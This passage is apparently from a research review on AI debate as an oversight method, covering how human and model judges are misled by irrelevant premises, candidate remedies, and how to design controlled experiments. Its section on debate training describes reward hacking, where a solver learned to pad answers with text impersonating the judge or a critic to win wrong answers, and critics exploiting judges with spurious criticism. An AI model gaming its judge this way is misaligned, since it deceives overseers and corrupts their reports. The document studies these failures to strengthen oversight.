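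*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, using judges with either mainstream or skeptical views. Carro and colleagues report that their own participants gained more than the people in that study. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied persuasion by one AI with no opponent. When people weren't confident at the start, models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones, but they were less successful at arguing for a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth. In one of the experiments, human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for the truth, but models didn't.

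If that is right, people can't rely on the truth being more persuasive when a single AI advises them about something unfamiliar. In a debate, the truth's advantage has to come from the opponent.

### Using models in place of human judges

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers who want to train models through debate would probably use another model as the judge most of the time. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's response to debate varies too much for this to be a safe substitution. GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, as described earlier. Here are some of the other models, none of which had instructions to hold a particular belief:

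| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the large drop for Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, is statistically significant. Gemma did no better than chance after reading debates about questions it could often answer correctly without them.

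The other three models were still far more accurate than the people, but they mostly knew the answers beforehand. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that they would be better judges of the questions debate is meant for, where the judge doesn't know the answer. Their high scores also left little room for improvement, so the comparison may understate how much debate can help a model that lacks the facts.

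To make the model judges more like misinformed people, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Misinformed people improved by 24 points. The comparison isn't very fair to the models, because the researchers told them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model may therefore have kept the false belief to play its role, even if it understood the argument.

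Adding more copies of the same judge doesn't solve the problem. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges that discussed the debate without having to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models with different personas, although with three judges this reversal could easily be chance.

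In the fictional-worlds experiment, the 8B judge picked the dishonest side about ten times as often as the 70B judge, given identical debates and no queries. Developers who tested a dishonest tactic on only one of these judges would get a poor estimate of how well it works on the other, and would have no particular reason to expect either estimate to hold for people.

A better test would give people and models the same debates about facts that neither knows. The detective debates come close, since both groups judged them without reading the stories. On the four neutral debates, the six models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right verdict 13 times out of 24 (54%), and people were right 51% of the time. Models could also be easy to manipulate. In one story, five of the six sided with the debater who accused the real culprit in the neutral debate, but none did after the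 other side used legal and technical jargon. But Liu and colleagues kept only debates that had swayed a model, so their results can't show whether models are easier to sway than people.

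## Ways to make a judge resist irrelevant material

Most of the remedies researchers have tested are for models solving problems alone. A judge could use some of them, though a remedy that improves solving doesn't necessarily improve judging. Debate also allows other remedies, because its rules can restrict what debaters say and how they support it, but there is less evidence that those work.

### Warnings, examples and votes

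The easiest remedy is to warn the model. Shi and colleagues began Codex's prompt by asking it to solve grade school maths problems and telling it to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions". Asking it to solve maths problems without giving the warning made no significant difference.

They also tried a worked example that contains a distractor. The question is how many apples Elsa and Anna have together, and the solution leaves out the irrelevant fact that Liz has 4 peaches. As a third remedy, they sampled 20 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer.

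In this table, "variants" is the share of all distracted problems that Codex solved, and "every variant" is the share of base problems for which no inserted sentence misled it:

| Remedy | Step-by-step: variants | Every variant | Least-to-most: variants | Every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 6% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Warning | 77.8% | 15% | 80.6% | 25% |
| Example with a distractor | 76.8% | 14% | 80.7% | 28% |
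| Warning and example | 78.1% | 17% | 82.8% | 28% |
| Majority vote | 88.1% | 30% | 93.4% | 45% |

Voting helped most, but even with the best method, some irrelevant sentence still beat the vote on 55 of the 100 base problems.

Shi and colleagues also report that at least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of problems, while the vote was right on 88.1% or 93.4%. If three solutions are right and twelve agree on the same wrong answer, the problem counts towards the 99.7% but the vote is wrong.

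When a judge chooses between two debaters repeatedly, its chance of being right at least once is almost meaningless as a measure of its skill. A judge that flipped a coin 20 times would pick the honest debater at least once in nearly every debate, failing in only about one in a million. Taking a majority vote of the judge's decisions is more useful, but it can backfire. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right each time, and its errors are independent, a majority of 21 votes is right about 83% of the time. If an irrelevant premise lowers that chance to 40%, the majority is right only 17% of the time. Voting reduces the effect of random errors but amplifies systematic ones, which are the kind a dishonest debater tries to cause.

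Warnings are easy to give a judge, but there is evidence that they aren't enough. In their debate training study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions. The critic's bluffs still easily swayed the weakened judge.

### Training on distractors

A model can also learn from many distracted problems instead of one example. Yang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 generated problems of up to 15 steps, with different amounts of irrelevant material. For two-step problems, "light" meant at most two distractors and "hard" meant at least five. The scores below require every step to be right:

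| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% | 17.1% |
| Light | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 69.4% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| Hard | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| Mixed | 73.2% | 78.1% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

Training on hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracted problems of up to 15 steps, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Even on problems with light distractors, it worked better than training on light distractors (78.4% against 67.2%). Training on light distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by almost 15 points and made the model worse on long problems, with or without distractors. Yang and colleagues don't explain this, and they trained only one very small model, so larger models may not follow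 the same pattern.

They then added a search at test time. The model proposes several next steps, a second model scores each partial solution, and the search continues from the best ones. They trained the scoring model on solutions to which they had added irrelevant steps and arithmetic mistakes. For the model trained on hard distractors, the search raised accuracy on problems with distractors from 78.0% to 79.5% when the problems had up to 15 steps, and from 18.6% to 24.2% when they were longer.

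The scoring model resembles a judge more than the solver does, because it assesses reasoning it didn't produce. But it learned from errors that a program had inserted, and a debater would choose errors that the scoring model tends to miss. Its training also needed a generator that could label the irrelevant steps, and most factual disputes have no such generator.

### Turning the problem into a graph

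Al Nazi and colleagues had models translate each arithmetic problem into a graph that a program can execute. Every quantity becomes a node, labeled as a distractor or not. In the problem about Karim's mangoes, the nodes would be his 18 mangoes, the 10 he gives away, his sister's 14, and a final node that subtracts 10 from 18. The program starts from the final node and computes only what that node depends on. The sister's mangoes can't affect the answer unless the model wrongly connects them to the final node.

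Al Nazi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to write such graphs, using 3,000 problems with finished graphs and 3,000 with only the answers. Across original and distracted problems, it scored 69.4% using an average of 359 tokens per problem, while the reasoning model Qwen 3 8B scored 71.4% using 3,128. The training problems contained an average of 0.21 distractors, compared with 2.7 in the distracted test problems, so the model didn't need much training on distractors.

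To measure the labels' effect, they trained models on finished graphs with and without them. On distracted problems from MSVAMP, one of their two source collections, the labels raised the 12B model's accuracy from 60.4% to 65.4% and a 4B model's from 39.5% to 42.4%. On the original problems, the labels added less than one point. The untrained 12B model had scored 48.7% on the same distracted problems with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the graph format and the training together contributed more than the labels did.

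A judge of logic puzzles could use a similar translation and have a program check which premises the conclusion depends on. The translation would then be the weak point, because a program can run without errors even if it connects the premises wrongly. When GPT-4.1 wrote ordinary Python programs for the distracted problems, about 95% of them ran, but only 56% gave the right answer on one collection and 50% on the other. Al Nazi and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs can't represent probabilistic reasoning, so the method doesn't extend to debates in which facts only make an answer more or less likely.

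### Rewarding attention to the right passage

Lee and colleagues tried rewarding a model for its reasoning as well as for right answers during reinforcement learning. The model earned a separate reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful passage in a marked part of its reasoning. A second model compared that part with a reference passage.

These are average scores on their eleven datasets when each question came with a passage written to resemble it:

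| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 24.6 | 41.6 | 6.3 |
| Special prompt | 25.0 | 42.2 | 14.4 |
| Training on example answers | 16.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 42.3 | 23.4 |
| Reward for the answer and the passage | 33.4 | 44.4 | 25.6 |

The additional reward raised each model's score by about two points. Lee and colleagues report a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from an average of 38.1 to 55.5. That appears to be an error, since the harmonic mean of the eleven scores they print is about 44.7.

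This method would suit judges well, although Lee and colleagues tested only solvers. A developer could reward a judge for picking the right debater and for naming the premises that settle the question. For a logic puzzle, the program that generates it can list these premises, so the reward is easy to calculate. For a dispute about a blockade, somebody would first have to decide which facts matter, and the judge would learn that person's mistakes too.

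### Citing premises step by step

Debate rules could require each debater to name the premises behind every step. When Chen and colleagues tested solvers in 2024, their instructions similarly called for a derivation that specified the premise used at each step, although the printed prompt only asked whether each step used a fact or a rule.

Models still invented premises. On problems with 12 needed rules in shuffled order and no distractors, the main error was an invented fact in 10% of GPT-4-turbo's answers and an invented rule in 3.5%. For PaLM 2-L, the figures were 21.5% and 11%. The study didn't test the models without the instruction, so it can't show whether asking for premises reduced these errors.

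Citations are more useful if somebody checks them. A program could search the problem for each cited premise, and would find no rule that dumpuses are yumpuses. The dishonest debater could get around this check by citing a real premise that doesn't support the step, such as "every yumpus is fruity" for "Max is fruity". So the program also has to test whether the cited premises entail each step.

With both checks, irrelevant premises can't get a false answer accepted in a puzzle whose rules have no exceptions. Consistent premises never entail the wrong answer, so at least one step in the argument for it must fail, however many true steps surround it. But a program that can check all this leaves little for the judge to do, so the checks work best on puzzles that hardly need a debate. They work less well when rules have exceptions. The argument "Tweety is a bird, and birds fly" uses real premises,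 and to reject it the program would have to search for the higher-priority rule about penguins.

The required format may also reduce accuracy. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a solver without a critic and asked it to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell faster than with free-form solutions. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The steps didn't have to cite premises, so the result is only a warning about imposing a format.

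### What a quotation check can't catch

Debate experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text often check quotations automatically. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a program searched the story for each quotation a debater had marked. It standardized the format of the quotation and the story, then labeled exact matches as verified and the others as unverified. Kenton and colleagues adapted this system in their 2024 experiments and told judges not to trust unverified quotations.

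A program that checks quotations against the source text is a good defence against invented evidence, but it can't detect irrelevance because it doesn't take the question into account. It would verify "every tumpus is a dumpus" whether the debate depends on that premise or the premise is a distractor.

Exact matching can approve a misleading fragment. A simple search for "rompus is fruity" would find it in the premise "No rompus is fruity". The honest debater or the judge would have to notice the missing "No".

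The quotation rules may also encourage padding. The 2024 debaters were told that repeating quotations brings no advantage and that they should always introduce more. A dishonest debater with no good evidence left could follow this instruction by adding true quotations that are irrelevant to the answer. In the fictional-worlds experiment, confirmed but irrelevant statements misled the smaller judge.

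### Asking what a fact would change

A possible remedy for that mistake is to have the judge estimate how likely a fact is under each answer before checking whether it is true. If the fact is equally likely under both, confirming it shouldn't change the verdict.

In the blockade debate, the Confederacy's continued hold on the mountain passes is about equally likely whether the Compact grew stronger or weaker relative to it. But suppose the judge thinks the Confederacy would be four times as likely to lose 60% of its toll revenue if the Compact grew stronger than if it grew weaker. Confirming that loss should then raise the judge's probability of "strengthened" from 50% to 80%.

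Some debate studies have asked about evidence quality less specifically. The debaters' instructions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* include a clear connection between evidence and conclusions among the judging criteria. Michael and colleagues had judges rate each debater's evidence on a scale whose lowest point was "Poor / irrelevant". That scale combines two faults, since excellent evidence can be irrelevant to the question.

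Asking the judge what a fact would change is still a proposal and has not been shown to help. It also relies on the judge whose weakness it is meant to correct. A judge that trusts a debater because the debater was right about the mountain passes may also accept the debater's explanation of why the passes matter.

### Word limits and challenges to relevance

Limiting length is one of the few debate remedies that researchers have tried during training. To stop the critic from winning through length alone, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized larger overruns more heavily. These measures kept the critic from dominating, except occasionally at 150 words, when it also became more aggressive.

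A good criticism can be short. In one example, the solver tried to minimize an expression by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive roots. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that the equation had only one real root at the value the solver used, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that length limits kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. The same would happen in deduction debates. A rule such as "every wumpus is a tumpus" takes five words, so a proof with 20 such rules uses 100 words before the honest debater has replied to anything. A fairer limit might apply to everything except a debater's proof, but this is only a suggestion.

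Another option is to let the opponent challenge a statement's relevance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) supports this indirectly. It notes that many errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A consultancy has no opponent to point out that evidence.

The theoretical version is stricter. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses debate with cross-examination, in which one debater makes claims about successive steps of a computation. If the other debater stops the exchange over a claim, the judge decides who is right about it, and that debater wins the whole debate. Debaters get no credit for other true statements. This works because the protocol specifies in advance how each step contributes to the answer, which debaters in an ordinary argument may dispute.

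Telling debaters to stay relevant doesn't work if irrelevant material earns them more reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told some critics to raise an error only if it changes the answer, and to confirm correct solutions. They told others to argue against the solution. After training, both groups quibbled in the same way, because both earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Giving debaters a right to challenge relevance could also fail, since a dishonest debater can challenge the premises that matter.

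### Debate training and reward hacking

The strongest evidence that an opponent can protect a judge comes from the August 2026 results of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. They studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high reward without doing the task well. Reward hacking that targets a judge is called "judge hacking", which Carro and colleagues describe as exploiting the judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases.

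The experiment compared training with and without a critic. In both cases, a fixed judge voted on whether the solver's final answer was right, and the solver earned reward in proportion to the judge's votes. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak.

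Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training with an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with an answer key. The two-point gain is small, but keeping it as training continues is valuable, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

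Some of the stability may come from slower learning, which could delay reward hacking by itself. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The comparison also rests on only three runs without a critic and four with one. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also raised the solver's accuracy, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

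The solver trained without a critic learned to fill its solutions with material irrelevant to the mathematics. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the solver must find how many orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch. The solver answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain. It added that the critic "can't find flaws" and that the case was an "easy win", and the judge agreed.

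The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, but the secretary may have typed it already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The solver's remarks about the critic don't address this mistake. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of *k* + 1 positions or be absent, which gives *k* + 2 orders. Adding these up over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704.

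Tricks like these seem to work across many questions. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, premise 3 is easier to satisfy than it looked, because a trained debater doesn't have to find a new distraction for each debate.

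A further experiment supports premise 4. The researchers trained a critic with access to the right answers against a fixed solver. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, so knowing the right answer wasn't enough to convince the judge. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from.

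### The risk of discarding a premise that matters

A judge that learns to ignore more material will sometimes discard necessary premises, and even a low error rate per premise can add up over a long argument. If the judge wrongly discards each necessary premise 2% of the time, independently, it will keep all four premises of the Max proof 92% of the time, but all the premises of a 20-premise proof only 67% of the time.

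Lee and colleagues found that methods that rewrite or reorganise a model's context removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task required. In Yang and colleagues' study, light training lowered accuracy on problems without irrelevant material. The model may have been discarding quantities it needed, but nobody has shown this.

Other remedies did little or no such harm. Codex's step-by-step accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems was 58.8% with the warning and 60.3% without it, which Shi and colleagues don't count as a drop. Hard training and the distractor labels didn't lower accuracy on clean problems either. But the necessary quantities in a school maths problem usually look necessary, so these are easy tests of whether a model discards too much.

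Rules with exceptions are harder to handle. If a higher-priority rule makes dumpuses fruity, the premise "every tumpus is a dumpus" can support a correct argument. A judge that had learned to dismiss side branches would reject that argument, and the dishonest debater would only have to call the premise a distraction.

A judge is therefore safer marking a premise as apparently irrelevant than deleting it. The honest debater can then object by showing how the premise changes the answer, and the judge still has the premise to check the objection against.

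## How to test a judge with controlled distractors

No published study seems to have varied the distractors inside a debate while keeping the question the same. Liu and colleagues came closest with their detective debates, but they varied how debaters presented a case, not which irrelevant premises they used. But researchers have already built most of the parts of such an experiment for other purposes.

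### The basic comparison

The simplest version has four conditions. The judge works alone or after a debate, and the problems have distractors or don't. These results are invented:

| | No distractors | Distractors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Judge with debate | 90% | 84% | 6 points |

The quantity of interest is the fall with debate minus the fall without it:

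(90 − 84) − (85 − 70) = −9 points.

A negative result means debate protected the judge from some of the harm. If the judge had scored only 68% with both debate and distractors, the result would be 22 − 15 = +7, which would mean the debaters had made the distractors more harmful.

Leaving out any of the conditions makes the result ambiguous. If you tested only debates, you might blame debate for the six-point fall, although this judge loses 15 points without debate. Testing only problems with distractors would show that debate adds 14 points, but you couldn't tell whether it adds as much on problems without distractors.

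A result of −9 is still compatible with premise 4, because six points of harm remain.

A judge working alone should choose between the same two answers as a judge who sees the debate. The BoardgameQA project didn't arrange this, but Carro and colleagues did by questioning each person before and after a debate. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing could carry over from an earlier one. However, people may stick to an answer they have already given. With a model judge, experimenters can avoid this problem by asking for each answer in a separate conversation.

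Distractors can also confuse the debaters. If they lead the honest debater to present a bad proof, the judge's accuracy may fall even if the distractors don't affect the judge directly. The experimenter could prevent this by giving the honest debater the generator's proof. Keeping only the debates in which the honest debater's own proof was valid would be worse, because those would tend to be the easier problems.

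### Which distractors, and who cites them

The test should vary the kind of distractor separately from the number. A reasonable set would include disconnected rules, connected rules that mislead a forward search, and connected rules that mislead a backward search, each tested with perhaps 5, 10 and 20 distractors.

The number of distractors should also vary independently of proof length. Yang and colleagues capped the total size of each problem, so longer proofs left less room for distractors. They adjusted their "light" and "hard" levels to fit, so "hard" doesn't mean the same number of distractors at every proof length.

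In a debate, it also matters who mentions the distractors. The experimenter can instruct the dishonest side, the honest side or neither to cite them. Here are three invented patterns of judge accuracy, all for problems that contain the same distractors:

| Who cites them | Persuasive for either side | Confusing from either side | Useful only to the dishonest side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 90% | 90% |
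| Dishonest side | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Honest side | 95% | 82% | 90% |

An experiment in which only the dishonest side cited distractors would find the same eight-point fall in all three cases, even though each case calls for a different remedy. If distractors make any case more persuasive, the judge needs to stop rewarding them. If they confuse the judge no matter which side uses them, the honest side should avoid them too. If they help only the dishonest side, they are probably hiding the gap in its argument, and the honest side should point to that gap.

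Liu and colleagues' analysis can be extended to separate these patterns. They coded each debate with a number *X*, which is +1 if the first speaker used the manipulation, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. Add a number *T*, which is +1 if the first speaker is right and −1 if the second is. The log-odds that the judge picks the first speaker are then

*α* + *βX* + *γT* + *κT*|*X*|.

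Here *α* is the judge's preference for whoever speaks first, and *γ* is the advantage of being right. *β* is the advantage of citing distractors, whether or not the speaker is right. *κ* is the change in the advantage of being right when either side cites distractors. In the table's first pattern, *β* is positive and *κ* is zero. In the second, *β* is zero and *κ* is negative. In the third, *β* and *κ* are equal in size and opposite in sign.

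Debaters won't always follow their instructions. In a synthetic problem, a program can count the distractors each side cited, and the experimenter should report those counts. But the main analysis should group debates by the instructions the debaters received. A debater may cite distractors when it has no better argument, so grouping debates by the number of distractors cited would mix the effect of distractors with the effect of a weak case.

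### Isolating the honest reply

Premise 4 is about what the honest side's reply accomplishes, so the experiment needs a version with no reply to the distractor. Liu and colleagues' design provides one because it left the opponent's speeches unchanged. Running each debate once with the original speeches and once with a reply that addresses the distractor would show how much a specific answer helps.

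In "double consultancy", two advisers argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, so neither can reply to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that the judge was about as accurate with this protocol as with debate, at around 77%. The paper concludes that either the debaters weren't meaningfully refuting each other or the judge wasn't benefiting from the refutations. If a test with distractors gave the same result, any protection would come from hearing a case for the right answer rather than from hearing that the distractors are irrelevant.

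### Controls

Every condition, including the one called "no distractors", should include the rule that Saparov and He added to PrOntoQA to block guessing. Otherwise, adding distractors would also remove the shortcut. Saparov and He inserted the rule at a random position and flipped a coin to decide whether to ask about the proof's conclusion or its negation. The coin flip matters because a judge that favors "true" would do well if "true" were always right. Islam and colleagues, whose distractor problems all had the answer True, acknowledge that a benchmark like theirs needs balanced labels.

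The debate itself can give the judge a shortcut if the wrong answer is just the right one with its statements negated, as in Kenton and colleagues' PrOntoQA task. The dishonest debater should write its own argument instead.

The experimenter should control for length in both the problem and the speeches. Replacing the distractors in the problem with filler text of the same length shows how much of the judge's drop in performance comes from having more to read. Word limits don't make the speeches equal in length. Carro and colleagues limited turns to 100 words and Kenton and colleagues to 150, but a debater can still write less than its opponent. The experimenter could compare a speech that cites distractors with one of equal length that repeats relevant premises.

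A solver, a program that works out what the premises entail, should confirm that the distractors are irrelevant. Islam and colleagues chose distractor symbols without checking them against the chain, and later found two problems in which a distractor shared a symbol with it. Checking only that the answer stays the same would miss distractors that allow a second proof of that answer.

For a chain of *k* necessary premises, *k* + 2 checks are enough to rule out the distractors, so a 20-premise proof needs 22. The solver first checks that all the premises are consistent and that the original *k* settle the question. It then removes each of the *k* in turn, keeping all the distractors, and checks whether the question becomes open. If it does every time, every set that settles the question contains all *k* premises, so no distractor belongs to a minimal set. Problems whose rules have exceptions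 need a different procedure.

Invented words keep the judge from answering from memory. PrOntoQA's "wumpuses" have been public since 2022, though, so new words would be safer. Islam and colleagues used random strings after finding that the alphabetical order of symbols such as A, B and C could reveal the order of the chain. Adding problems about real categories, some with true rules and some with false ones, would show whether distractors do more harm when they agree with what the judge already believes.

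Finally, each side should speak first equally often. The people in the detective study favored the first speaker, while a model judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) favored the second speaker when that speaker could respond to the first within the same round. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often had a position bias, which was larger in debate than in the other protocols. They also found that randomizing the order was enough, without running every debate in both orders.

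### How many debates it takes

Small tests can make a judge look more reliable than it is. For example, several of Islam and colleagues' models got all 20 problems right at a given number of distractors. For a perfect score on *n* problems, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion, is

*n* / (*n* + 1.96²).

With 20 problems, this is 20/23.84, or about 84%, so a judge that gets one problem in six wrong could plausibly get all 20 right. To raise the lower end to 95%, the judge would have to get 73 out of 73 right.

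Comparing two conditions takes many more debates. Suppose the true accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*. The number of debates needed in each condition is approximately

[1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. This gives:

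| Fall in accuracy | Debates per condition |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 141 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,534 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,319 |

Saparov and He used 400 problems per condition, which by this standard was almost enough to detect a fall from 95% to 90%. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task. With separate sets of 128 debates, an experimenter could reliably detect only falls from 95% to about 84% or lower.

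These figures are for detecting a single fall in accuracy, but the crossed design compares two falls. Detecting the invented nine-point difference between them would take about 545 judgments in each of the four conditions, or 2,180 in total. When the accuracies are similar, detecting a difference between two falls takes about twice as many judgments per condition as detecting a single fall of the same size.

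Testing a judge on the same problems with and without distractors can reduce the number of verdicts needed. Suppose distractors lower a judge's accuracy from 95% to 90% by turning 6% of its verdicts from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Detecting this drop would take about 218 problems, each judged twice, instead of 435 separate problems per condition. The saving disappears if the judge's mistakes in the two versions are unrelated.

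Repeating debates on the same problem provides less information than running the same number of debates on different problems, because verdicts on the same problem tend to be correlated. If an experimenter runs three debates per problem and the verdicts on a problem have a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs twice as many debates in total as it would with one debate per problem. Detecting the fall from 95% to 90% would then take 870 debates per condition, on 290 problems.

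Testing three kinds of distractor, in three quantities and under three rules about who cites them, takes 27 conditions, or 11,745 debates at 435 per condition. This is feasible with model judges, since Carro and colleagues' 2026 study analysed more than 75,000 model judgments. But with so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so the experimenter should name the main comparison in advance. Liu and colleagues registered their main hypothesis before the study and corrected for testing four manipulations separately.

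Tests with people have to be narrower, but they can still be affordable. Liu and colleagues paid each person $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. At that rate, 870 people would cost at most $4,350 before recruitment fees. If accuracy were closer to 60%, as it often is for people judging debates, detecting a five-point drop would require over 3,000 people and cost up to about $15,000.

### When scores are close to 100%

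Distractors barely lower the accuracy of the best current models. In the 2026 deduction benchmark, 20 connected distractors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by less than one point. If the judge solves almost every problem without debate, the experiment can't show whether debate protects it from distractors.

When accuracy is close to 100%, the result can also depend on how you measure the drop. Suppose distractors lower a judge's accuracy from 70% to 60% when it works alone and from 97% to 91% with debate. Measured in percentage points, debate reduced the harm from ten to six. But the judge's errors increased by a third when it worked alone and tripled with debate. Percentage points are the better main measure for someone who plans to rely on the verdicts, because they show how many more verdicts are wrong. The experimenter should still report both measures.

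One solution is to make the problems harder until the judge scores perhaps 70–85% alone without distractors. Lengthening the proofs is a better way to lower the score than turning off the judge's reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 lost many more points to distractors with reasoning off than with it on, so a test without reasoning could exaggerate the weakness of the judge developers would actually use. Replacing the judge with a smaller model has a similar drawback.

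The experimenter can also measure changes too small to reverse a verdict. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* scored human judges' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If distractors lower the probability a judge gives the right answer from 95% to 60%, the score rises from 0.0025 to 0.16, even though the verdict is still right. For a model judge, the share of repeated samples that choose an answer could be used in place of a stated probability.

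### Dishonest debaters that argue badly

A judge may also pass the test because the debater trying to mislead it was weak. Kenton and colleagues point out that honesty was one of the things their debaters had been trained for, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers. Debaters trained to be truthful might also agree with each other in different words, so Carro and colleagues' 2026 study required them to stick to a consistent general position.

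The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues provides some evidence that a debater's beliefs affect how persuasive it is. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their positions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept 145 questions on which the models answered consistently. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and were more persuasive when they argued for their stated positions.

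But a model arguing against its beliefs may not be half-hearted. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments directly and rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. If this carries over to logic puzzles, a model assigned the wrong side may use fewer irrelevant premises than a determined liar would. It may not carry over, because the debated questions had no provably right answers, and arguing against a moral view may be quite different from arguing against a proof.

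Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their study with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless. Researchers can also train debaters to win. In the self-play study, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with these debaters than with debaters that had only the initial training. That is encouraging for debate, but both sides had improved, so researchers who want to stress-test the judge should also try training only the dishonest side.

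In deduction problems, a program can write the dishonest arguments, so the experimenter doesn't have to rely on a model's willingness to lie. The program can list every premise that would link a true conclusion to the wrong answer, such as "dumpuses are yumpuses", and write an argument around each. The experimenter can try these arguments on the judge, keep the most successful ones, and test them on new problems. New problems are essential because the best of many arguments will look effective on the original ones partly by luck.

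Whichever debater the experimenter uses, they should first test whether it can win, for example in consultancy, where it argues to the judge without an opponent. If it can't mislead the judge even then, a high judge score in debate is very weak evidence that the honest side's reply helped. The judge's success is much better evidence that having an opponent helps if the debater often wins in consultancy but seldom in debate, on the same problems and with the same distractors.
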